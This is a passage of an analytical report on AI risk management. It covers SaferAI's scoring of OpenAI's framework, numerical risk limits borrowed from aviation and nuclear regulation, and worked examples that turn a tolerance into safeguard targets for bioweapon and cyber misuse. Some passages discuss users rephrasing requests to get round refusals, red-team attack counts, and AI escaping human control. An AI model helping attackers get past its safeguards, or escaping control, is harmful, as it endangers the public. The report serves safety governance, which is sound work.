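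A company that copied its competitors' best answer to every criterion would score just 23% on risk tolerance and 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices such as risk committees and internal audits from banks and nuclear operators, whereas analysing AI risk may require methods that nobody has developed yet. The lack of methods is a fair explanation for why companies can't measure their risk well, but a less convincing reason for not stating a limit. A town can decide what chance of a flood it would accept before anyone has measured the river. However, a limit wouldn't constrain a company much if nobody could measure risk against it.

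### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI graded OpenAI against criteria from its own risk-management proposal, published earlier in 2025, and three of the people who wrote the proposal also worked on the study. The proposal calls for a risk tolerance stated as a probability and a severity, so OpenAI's 16% mainly shows that OpenAI hasn't done what SaferAI recommends. It isn't independent evidence that companies with a numerical tolerance are safer.

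SaferAI replies that its proposal adapts long-established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and that regulators and investors may expect similar assurances from AI companies. It calls the benchmark deliberately aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It also notes that its criteria resemble parts of the EU's code of practice. The resemblance is limited on this item because the Code doesn't require numerical probabilities.

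SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. G42's score of 7% on risk tolerance shows no sign of favouritism.

Another problem is that the study rates what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also covered other public documents, such as research papers and the reports that accompany new models. SaferAI dropped these documents because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a report on one model may describe a one-time practice, and because including them would have favored companies that publish a lot. It admits that it may now underrate companies with good internal practices and overrate those that break their promises. It cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. But SaferAI argues that companies should document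 their internal practices publicly, since frameworks are supposed to let outsiders hold them to account.

OpenAI may have an internal risk tolerance that SaferAI didn't count. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7, describes how the company rates risks by likelihood and impact and compares them with "defined risk thresholds". The company then sorts them into acceptable risks within its tolerance, risks that require mitigation, and unacceptable risks above its tolerance.

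This sounds like a stated limit, and OpenAI says the process draws partly on its preparedness framework. But the types of risk it mentions are compliance, security, reputational and operational, which suggests an ordinary corporate risk register. A company might well set a precise limit for regulatory fines without setting one for pandemics. If the thresholds do cover severe harm, OpenAI could answer much of the objection by publishing them.

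SaferAI also concedes that it checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is adequate. It gives the example of a company that gets a high score for defining capability thresholds but sets them too high to catch dangerous models. The scores therefore can't be used to judge SaferAI's separate argument that OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are too close to catastrophe.

SaferAI's grades depend on judgement. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed every score, and SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. It acknowledges that the line between grades such as "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" isn't always sharp.

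Some of the grades do look inconsistent. OpenAI got 10% on the second criterion for defining severe harm as "thousands" of deaths, while xAI got 0% despite giving the more precise figure of 100. A table from July 2025 raises further doubts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, used nearly the same criteria and weights in its *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) as SaferAI did in its study. It also gave OpenAI 16% for risk tolerance, with the same grades of 50%, 10% and 0% for the definition. But it gave xAI 57%, 44 points more than SaferAI did a few months later.

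xAI had meanwhile adopted a new framework, but the list of changes in SaferAI's study doesn't mention xAI's risk tolerance. The wording of the criteria had also become stricter, from a tolerance for "most" risks to one for "all" risks, which could account for part of the drop. OpenAI's overall score for risk analysis and evaluation also fell, from 34% to 28%, although its framework hadn't changed.

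The difference between 16% and 22% may therefore not mean much, and a change of a few points isn't good evidence of progress. The finding that OpenAI states no acceptable probability is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on the scoring.

How serious this defect is depends partly on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a working document, which helps a company develop its own methods, and a public commitment, which lets others check its conduct. Vague language may be sensible in a working document while a company is still learning, but it is harder to defend in a public commitment, especially a legally binding one. The researchers find that current frameworks work better as working documents, but they don't take a position on which purpose frameworks should serve.

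### Other ratings and OpenAI's newer framework

The Future of Life Institute also grades companies as a whole, and OpenAI does better there. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked OpenAI second, partly because it had "outlined a more robust risk management approach in its safety framework". OpenAI was still second in December, although the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found "critical gaps in risk management and safety planning" across the industry.

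The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, citing a broader set of tests and a variety of outside testers. Anthropic remained first overall with 2.66 to OpenAI's 2.28, on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

OpenAI can rank first in the institute's Risk Assessment category and still score 16% on SaferAI's risk tolerance item. The institute credited OpenAI for how thoroughly it looks for dangerous abilities. SaferAI's item concerns how much danger OpenAI will accept once it has found them, which a company can leave unstated even if its testing is very good.

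AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, likewise covers much more than written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Meta 5% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while their own study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to their study's focus on explicit commitments. Meta's first place on risk tolerance is therefore a poor guide to how safely it behaves overall.

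All of SaferAI's grades for OpenAI concern the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, after the study, and SaferAI doesn't appear to have rated it. It would probably score about the same on risk tolerance as the older document. Its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion is more precise than the older document's "thousands" of deaths, but xAI's similar figure scored only 50% on the first criterion. OpenAI mentions "acceptable risk levels" without defining them, which would earn little or nothing on the criteria that require probabilities. To score much higher, OpenAI would have to state what chance of 50 deaths it would accept.

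## Setting an acceptable level of risk: the numbers proposed

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have set acceptable levels of risk for decades. Their numbers range from 1 in 10,000 to one in many billions, partly because the regulators count different things, such as a fault in one aircraft during an hour of flight or damage to one reactor over a year. A company that used one of these numbers for AI without checking what it covers could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

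### One in a billion flight hours

Writers on AI risk often cite a figure from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), that each catastrophic failure condition should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A catastrophic failure condition is a malfunction that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA allows a higher probability, up to about one in 10 million per flight hour, for a failure that might kill or seriously injure a few people.

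British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from their standard for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all system failures combined. They found it impractical to analyse every possible failure to check the total, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit.

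One in a billion is therefore the limit for a single kind of failure, and the limit for all failures combined is a hundred times higher. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the proposal behind SaferAI's grading criteria, mistakenly treats the FAA's figure as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and converts it to one accident in 114,155 years of flying. By the British regulators' arithmetic, the limit for accidents caused by system failures would be closer to one in 1,140 years. The FAA also warns that its values are not goals for the accident rate.

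The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone either. Aircraft makers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Reactors in the United States

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that people should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. It then roughly defined "significant" in numbers. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

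Those limits depend on who lives near the plant, so the commission also looked for figures that describe the reactor itself. In 1990 it endorsed a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". Core damage needn't kill anyone, because the containment building may keep the radioactive material inside. For a large release into the environment, the commission had proposed a stricter guideline of less than 1 in a million per year of operation, but it hadn't defined "large". NRC staff (1998) reported that, after years of work on a definition, they had concluded that they couldn't develop the guideline as proposed. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, the objective now in wide use is 1 in 100,000 per year for a large early release.

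The commission left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. This exclusion weakens the analogy with AI, because many of the harms that OpenAI worries about, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen, are closer to sabotage than to an accident such as a burst pipe.

### British and Dutch limits

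British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This approach goes back to a 1974 British law, and many industries abroad have copied it. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is among several bodies that use 1 in a million a year as a limit for individuals.

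A limit on individual risk protects somebody who lives beside a plant, but it is a poor guide for a technology that could hurt people anywhere. If all eight billion people in the world faced an extra risk of death of one in a million a year, about 8,000 of them would die from it each year. The invented model from earlier has a one in 2,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 3,000 people. Spread across the world's population, that adds about one in five billion to each person's yearly risk of death, which is far inside the "broadly acceptable" range.

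Regulators therefore set separate limits on societal risk, the chance that many people die in a single event. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable and a 1 in a million chance as acceptable. The risk from the invented model is far above these limits.

The Dutch nuclear regulator is stricter about large accidents. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people may be at most 1 in 100,000 divided by N². That allows 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter each time the death toll rises tenfold, whereas a limit based only on the expected number of deaths would become ten times stricter. The regulator therefore treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than a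 hundred accidents with ten deaths each.

A rule like this would fill one gap in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which doesn't distinguish between 3,000 deaths and three million. But its limits soon become too low for anyone to verify. The limit would be about one in nine billion a year for 3,000 deaths and one in nine quadrillion for three million.

| Who set it | What the figure covers | Limit |
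|---|---|---|
| British regulators in the 1960s and later; FAA | One kind of catastrophic system failure in an aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| NRC | Core damage in one reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British nuclear regulator | Death of an individual member of the public, per plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| British regulators of dangerous transport | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
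| Dutch nuclear regulator | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion per year |
| Swiss environment office | An accident that kills 1,000 people, at fixed installations and in tunnels | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss figures for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap may come from scope, since a limit for one tunnel has to be far stricter than a limit for a whole country's freight to offer similar protection. Still, other industries have no single standard for how much risk society accepts.

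### Figures proposed for AI

Campos and colleagues describe two ways to state a risk tolerance. In the long run, they prefer numbers for both severity and probability. Until developers can measure severity well enough, they may describe a harmful scenario in words, but they should still give it a numerical probability.

Their example of a scenario is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Their fully numerical example is a chance of less than 1% per year of $500 million in economic damage, the same figure that Stelling and colleagues use in their glossary. (The wording in the original is garbled and literally refers to damage "below $500M".)

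Campos and colleagues use these examples to illustrate the form and call the second one fictional. They would look lax as actual limits compared with the figures in the table. A 10% chance each year comes to about 65% over ten years. The scenario does not specify whether "damage" means an hour without electricity or a month, so two readers could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether the limit had been broken. A 1% chance each year comes to about 26% over 30 years, although a $500 million loss is small compared with the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

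Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI provide a template with blanks. For example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They don't fill in X or Y. The closest they come to a figure is remarking that a company releasing a model could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. This could mean 0.01 percentage points, which is an added risk of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01% of the existing risk. If the existing risk were 1%, the second reading would give an added risk of only one in a million.

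They also discuss what period the limit should cover. A 12-month limit would fit a company's yearly business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so an attack that began with this year's model could happen after the 12 months end and not be counted.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), covers a wider range of harms, including discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They recommend thresholds for some outcomes, but say that they don't draw explicit red lines or give definitive estimates of likelihood. Their advice is mostly about method. They recommend comparing each risk with a suitable base case, setting stricter limits on likelihood for more severe harms, leaving a margin for error, and accepting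 thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Their wide scope makes a numerical limit harder to write, because a yearly probability suits a single event such as an attack better than it suits discrimination by hiring software, which accumulates across thousands of small decisions.

A company could also state its tolerance entirely in words. Koessler and colleagues give the example "only proceed if risk is deemed low", and note that such limits appear to be very uncommon among regulators. The FAA and the NRC use verbal standards, but unlike OpenAI they attach numbers to them.

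### Test scores that look like tolerances

A framework can contain many percentages without stating an acceptable level of risk. The $500 million figure from Campos and colleagues is part of a longer rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of that much damage below 1% a year. The acceptable level of risk is the 1%, while the 60% is the test score at which the developer must act. Deriving one from the other takes a separate set of estimates.

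The two are easiest to confuse when the score measures a safeguard. Suppose a company promises to release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests in a test. This limits the share of requests answered in the test to 5%, but it can be mistaken for a 5% limit on risk. Suppose also that 200 people a year each make one serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and the model answers ten of them. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1%. If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the yearly chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower with the same refusal rate.

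Persistent users widen the gap. Somebody who rephrases a request 20 times, with an independent one-in-20 chance of success each time, has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A limit on how often a model lies in a test has the same weakness, because it doesn't account for the consequences of the lies.

### Per model, per company or for the whole industry

Suppose a regulator allowed a developer a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, the level that British regulators consider unacceptable for dangerous transport. The chance of at least one such event in 30 years is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. If ten developers each use the full allowance, and their risks are independent, the chance over the same period rises to 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. That is about one in 34, which might surprise people who had agreed to "1 in 10,000".

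Keeping the total risk at 1 in 10,000 a year would limit each of the ten developers to 1 in 100,000. A developer with five models in use would then be limited to 1 in 500,000 per model.

A limit per model is the easiest to apply, because a company can check it before a release without knowing what anyone else is doing. But each new model gets its own allowance, so a company could increase its total by splitting one product into two models. Under the NRC's core damage figure, each reactor likewise gets its own allowance.

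A limit per company removes the incentive to split products. Campos and colleagues compare it to a budget, which a developer could allocate mostly to the areas where it expects the greatest benefits. A developer that wants to concentrate on coding, for example, could accept more cyber risk and less of other risks. However, total risk would still grow as new companies entered the market. Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and a single company can't divide that total among its competitors.

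Regulators can convert limits on individual hazards into one limit on their combined risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. The regulator replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three hazards combined, which kept the overall standard about the same and simplified licensing.

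### Total risk or added risk

A limit can apply to the total risk of a harm or only to the risk that a model adds. For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the added risk. It would be odd to forbid a model because of attacks that criminals would have carried out anyway. For a harm that only AI could cause, such as a model escaping human control, there is no existing risk to subtract.

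They want companies to state the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

The difficulty with limiting added risk is choosing the baseline. If the baseline includes the models a company expects its competitors to release, each company can justify its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's. The NRC's 0.1% rule also limits added risk relative to a baseline, but that baseline is the risk of accidental death or cancer from all other causes, which a reactor operator can hardly change. OpenAI could fix the baseline for a numerical limit at 2021, as it already does for biological uplift.

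### Whether benefits count

Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have mostly copied limits from other industries. Some have looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving, and a few have used cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI because no other industry offers comparable benefits. A model that speeds up vaccine research might save more people than it endangers, and a limit set without considering this could lead to preventable deaths.

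They would count benefits when setting the limit, so a more useful technology would get a looser one. They read the common advice to ignore benefits above an unacceptable level of risk as applying only once the limit is set. This distinction matters because if a company could reset the limit before each launch, an attractive enough product would always justify a little more risk.

The benefits of AI are hard to measure. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and estimated the benefits from company revenue, but revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Weighing benefits against deaths also raises a question of fairness, because the people who die in an attack may have gained nothing from the model that made it possible.

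The NRC's approach suggests a more modest test, which is to compare a technology's risk with that of its practical alternatives. The NRC's second goal for nuclear power was that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity. In 1980 its advisory committee of reactor experts estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed a maximum of ten delayed cancer deaths from accidents for the same amount of nuclear power. For an AI model, a fair comparison might be the same model released six months later or with stricter safeguards. The benefit to weigh against the risk would then be only what people would lose from the delay or restrictions, which is much smaller than the benefit of having AI at all.

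### Who decides

Campos and colleagues say that regulators should in principle set the limit, through a democratically legitimate process. Koessler and colleagues agree, because an AI company gains from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to choose a looser limit than the public would. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be set through deliberation among several groups, including developers, governments and independent experts.

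The NRC went through such a process. Its advisory committee asked for numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and proposed trial figures in 1980. The commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982, began a two-year trial of a revised version in 1983, and adopted the final goals in 1986. The process let critics argue about specific numbers, but it took seven years. OpenAI rated a model Critical less than three years after its first Preparedness Framework.

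That is the best argument for asking companies to go first. Campos and colleagues want developers to set and document their own limits until regulators have consulted the public and set them instead. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could publish a provisional figure now, and a regulator could tighten it later.

A company that sets its own limit when it already has a rough idea of its model's risk can choose a number just above that risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk is found is acceptable. They also warn that a limit gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates, which is one of several reasons to doubt that anyone can estimate these risks reliably enough. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

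According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union announced at the 2024 Seoul summit that they intended to define thresholds for frontier AI before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The European code and the Californian law came later, and neither includes an acceptable probability.

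## Turning an acceptable level of risk into thresholds and safeguard targets

Suppose OpenAI announced that it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models help someone kill a thousand people. Staff testing a new model would still have to work out which test scores are too high and how good the safeguards must be to keep the risk within that limit.

### From a tolerance to a pair of indicators

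Campos and colleagues describe a procedure in which a developer starts with a risk tolerance and builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. Where possible, the developer estimates a number for each step, such as how many people try, how likely they are to succeed, or how much damage follows. Nuclear engineers do something similar with diagrams that trace an accident forward from the first fault and backward from the disaster.

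The risk model lets the developer replace a probability it can't observe with two things it can measure. A key risk indicator stands in for the level of risk, and is usually a score on a test of a dangerous ability. A key control indicator stands in for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get round the model's refusals. The developer sets thresholds for them in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet the matching one.

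A developer that fixes any two of the tolerance and the two thresholds has also fixed the third. Campos and colleagues think a developer usually has to start with the safeguards available and work out how capable a model can be without exceeding the tolerance, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. In principle, it could instead choose a tolerance, build whatever model it liked and then work out how good the safeguards had to be.

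If the developer can't meet the control target, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development until it can. (OpenAI promises to halt development only at Critical.) They also want developers to do most of the risk management work before the final training run, when there is still time to build better security and less commercial pressure to launch. Developers can often predict a model's abilities, and therefore which thresholds it will probably cross, from the computing power they plan to use.

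The procedure has no separate step for a safety margin. Its closest equivalent is a requirement that tests produce an upper bound on a model's abilities, so that the model doesn't cross a threshold unnoticed. OpenAI, however, treats its test results as a lower bound. A developer that used a lower bound in this calculation would set its safeguard target too low unless it added a margin.

OpenAI has rough equivalents of both kinds of threshold in its indicative thresholds for test scores and its efficacy thresholds for safeguards. But it hasn't published a risk model connecting particular test scores to particular safeguard standards.

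### The High level in biology, with invented numbers

Suppose OpenAI tolerates an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills a thousand people or more. This tolerance comes from a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances, and every other figure in the example is invented. The example concerns novices, as the High level in biology does.

Suppose also that 50 novices try to carry out such an attack each year. Without safeguards, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, say from 0.1% to 0.5%. Here "success" means making and releasing the pathogen. Most releases would kill few people, but 2% of them kill a thousand or more. The added risk is then:

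50 × 0.004 × 0.02 = 0.004 a year

The added risk comes to 1 in 250 a year, 40 times the tolerance. (Strictly, this figure is the expected number of extra attacks, but when it is this small it is almost the same as the probability of one.) To bring the added risk down to the tolerance, the safeguards must remove 39/40 of it, so the control target is a 97.5% reduction.

The same arithmetic gives the risk indicator. Without safeguards, the model would reach the tolerance once it raised a novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. The limit would be 0.1 points with safeguards that remove 90% of the risk, and 0.4 points with safeguards that remove 97.5%.

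Nobody could measure such small differences directly, because reliably detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, even with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, would require a trial with about 3,000 people in each group. The developer would instead have to ask experts what test score corresponds to that much uplift. If they settled on 70% in a test of fixing failed laboratory procedures, the finished rule would be that a model scoring 70% needs safeguards that remove at least 97.5% of the added risk.

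Since attackers can rephrase a refused request, stopping 97.5% of them requires a refusal rate much higher than 97.5%. If each attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the model has to refuse all but about one in 800 requests.

The uplift is the least certain of the inputs, and the target depends heavily on it:

| Uplift per novice | Added risk per year without safeguards | Multiple of the tolerance | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove | Simulated attacks that must all fail |
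|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 percentage points | 1 in 2,500 | 4 | 75% | 11 |
| 0.4 percentage points | 1 in 250 | 40 | 97.5% | 119 |
| 4 percentage points | 1 in 25 | 400 | 99.75% | 1,197 |

The last column shows how many consecutive full attempts by red-teamers would have to fail before OpenAI could be 95% confident of meeting the target. It assumes that the red-teamers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. A company could run 11 such attempts in a week or two, but 1,197 would be a very large project.

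If OpenAI built its safeguards for the middle row and the bottom row turned out to be true, the remaining risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. Taking an average doesn't remove the problem. If the three values are equally likely, the average uplift is 1.48 percentage points and the target is 99.3%, but nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest value. Two people who disagreed only about whether to take the highest value seriously would still set very different targets.

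Even so, a calculation like this would put numbers on OpenAI's wording. "Meaningful" help would mean an uplift of more than 0.01 percentage points, and "sufficiently minimize" would mean a reduction of 97.5%. Outsiders could then dispute each input. A criminologist might say that 50 attempts a year is far too many, and an epidemiologist might say that 2% is too low.

With a stated limit, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would also know what to do when safeguards fall just short. Suppose tests show that the safeguards remove 95% of the risk. The remaining risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit, so the group could not approve the release as planned. It could propose a narrower release that kept the model from half of the 50 novices, which would bring the risk down to the limit. The current wording would let the group approve or reject the original plan.

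Campos and colleagues would also stop development. That seems stricter than this example requires, because novices can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals it, and better security could address the risk of theft.

### One step of a cyberattack

SaferAI has tried to replace invented inputs with expert estimates, starting with cyber risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a criminal group sends targeted emails to a large American company, installs malware on its systems, moves through the network and steals data or money. Experts estimated the chance of success for only one step, installing the malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

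The experts looked at five of the hacking exercises in Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise to write down a private estimate, discuss it in one of two groups, and revise it.

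Seven of the 20 invited experts finished, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The other five thought that models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve even the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

That last range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. On the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group gave final estimates between 55% and 60%, while both experts in the other gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Both groups had the same information about the model. Murray and colleagues conclude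 that more puzzles won't help, and recommend studies that directly measure how much better people do with AI.

The raw estimates also show what changed after the discussion. On the fourth exercise, the two groups' averages went from about 52% and 34% to 58% and 33%, widening the gap between them from 18 points to 25. Agreement within each group grew, with one expert moving from 40% to 55%, towards the rest of the group. With only five people, these changes could easily be chance.

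One group thought the model added 33 percentage points to the 25% baseline and the other thought it added eight, about a fourfold difference. In the biology example, cutting the uplift to a quarter of its size would lower the safeguard target from 97.5% to 90%.

### Nine complete attacks

In December 2025, SaferAI moved on to modelling whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with AI at two levels of ability. They then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible yearly damage in dollars.

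Companies already estimate their expected losses from cyberattacks with a method called FAIR, which uses the same kind of simulation, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Murray and colleagues added a link between the estimates and an AI model's scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

Getting the estimates took a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each gave up to 50 estimates in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

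In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage, and AI that could solve every exercise in both test sets increased it further. The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. At least some of this apparent fall came from the method, because Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original no-AI estimates, which lowered the averages. The simulated experts' own explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

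Both human and simulated experts covered the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. If the humans were closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

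The human experts weren't very consistent either. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain and give a wider range. Some did this, but others hardly did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its no-AI level, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

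Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their estimates also cover only half of the procedure. They don't set a tolerance, and they assume attackers have full access to the model's abilities because determined users can still get round safeguards. They suggest a later version could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets through the safeguards. Until somebody does that, the models can't produce a control target, so SaferAI hasn't published a real example of the full calculation even for cyber risk, where it has done the most work.

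More recently, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting the companies' own thresholds into expected harm so that outsiders can compare them. It defines expected harm as the number of attacks a year, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. It then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and releasing the weights can count as more.

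For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate.) A model that increased global cybercrime by 0.2% would add $1 billion of damage a year, and nobody could detect that in a total this uncertain. They say that their other inputs, such as success rates and the release adjustments, are their own illustrative assumptions. An auditor could therefore use their cyber model to decide what to measure, but not yet to judge whether OpenAI has set its High threshold in the right place.

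They also describe companies' current thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. This judgement fits SaferAI's claim about how OpenAI set its High and Critical thresholds, but it covers only published documents.

### Biology and loss of control

Anterola and colleagues also applied their method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number, so they instead describe what evidence is missing.

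Other researchers have been willing to estimate the link between test results and harm that the worked example needed. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts the results of biological tests into estimates of risk. It gives the author's low, middle and high estimates, with the reviewers' median answers for comparison. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe estimates by Righetti and Halstead that begin with a hypothetical finding, such as AI enabling an extra ten in every hundred science undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti and Halstead then estimate how much this would raise the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic.

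Much of the dispute over biological uplift concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and can't easily get from a text. If making a pathogen takes a lot of it, a chatbot's instructions will help a novice very little. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. Growing a virus takes different skills, so the case doesn't settle the matter, but a reader persuaded by it would move towards the bottom row of the biology table.

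History provides one check. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is loose, because thirty years without an attack of a given kind would still be compatible with a yearly chance of about 10%, a thousand times the tolerance in the example.

SaferAI designed its method for loss of control too, but has applied it in depth only to cyber risk, and nobody seems to have published a comparable model of loss of control in 2026. The method starts with how often something happens without AI and estimates how much AI changes that rate. For a harm that has never happened, the starting rate is zero, and multiplying it by any estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. Murray and colleagues faced a similar problem in their cyber study, which gives the example of amateurs attacking a uranium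 processing plant. A modeller would have to choose the number of attackers and attempts with almost no evidence. Loss of control is even harder to model because there may be no human attackers to count.

### How the estimates go wrong, and how to tell

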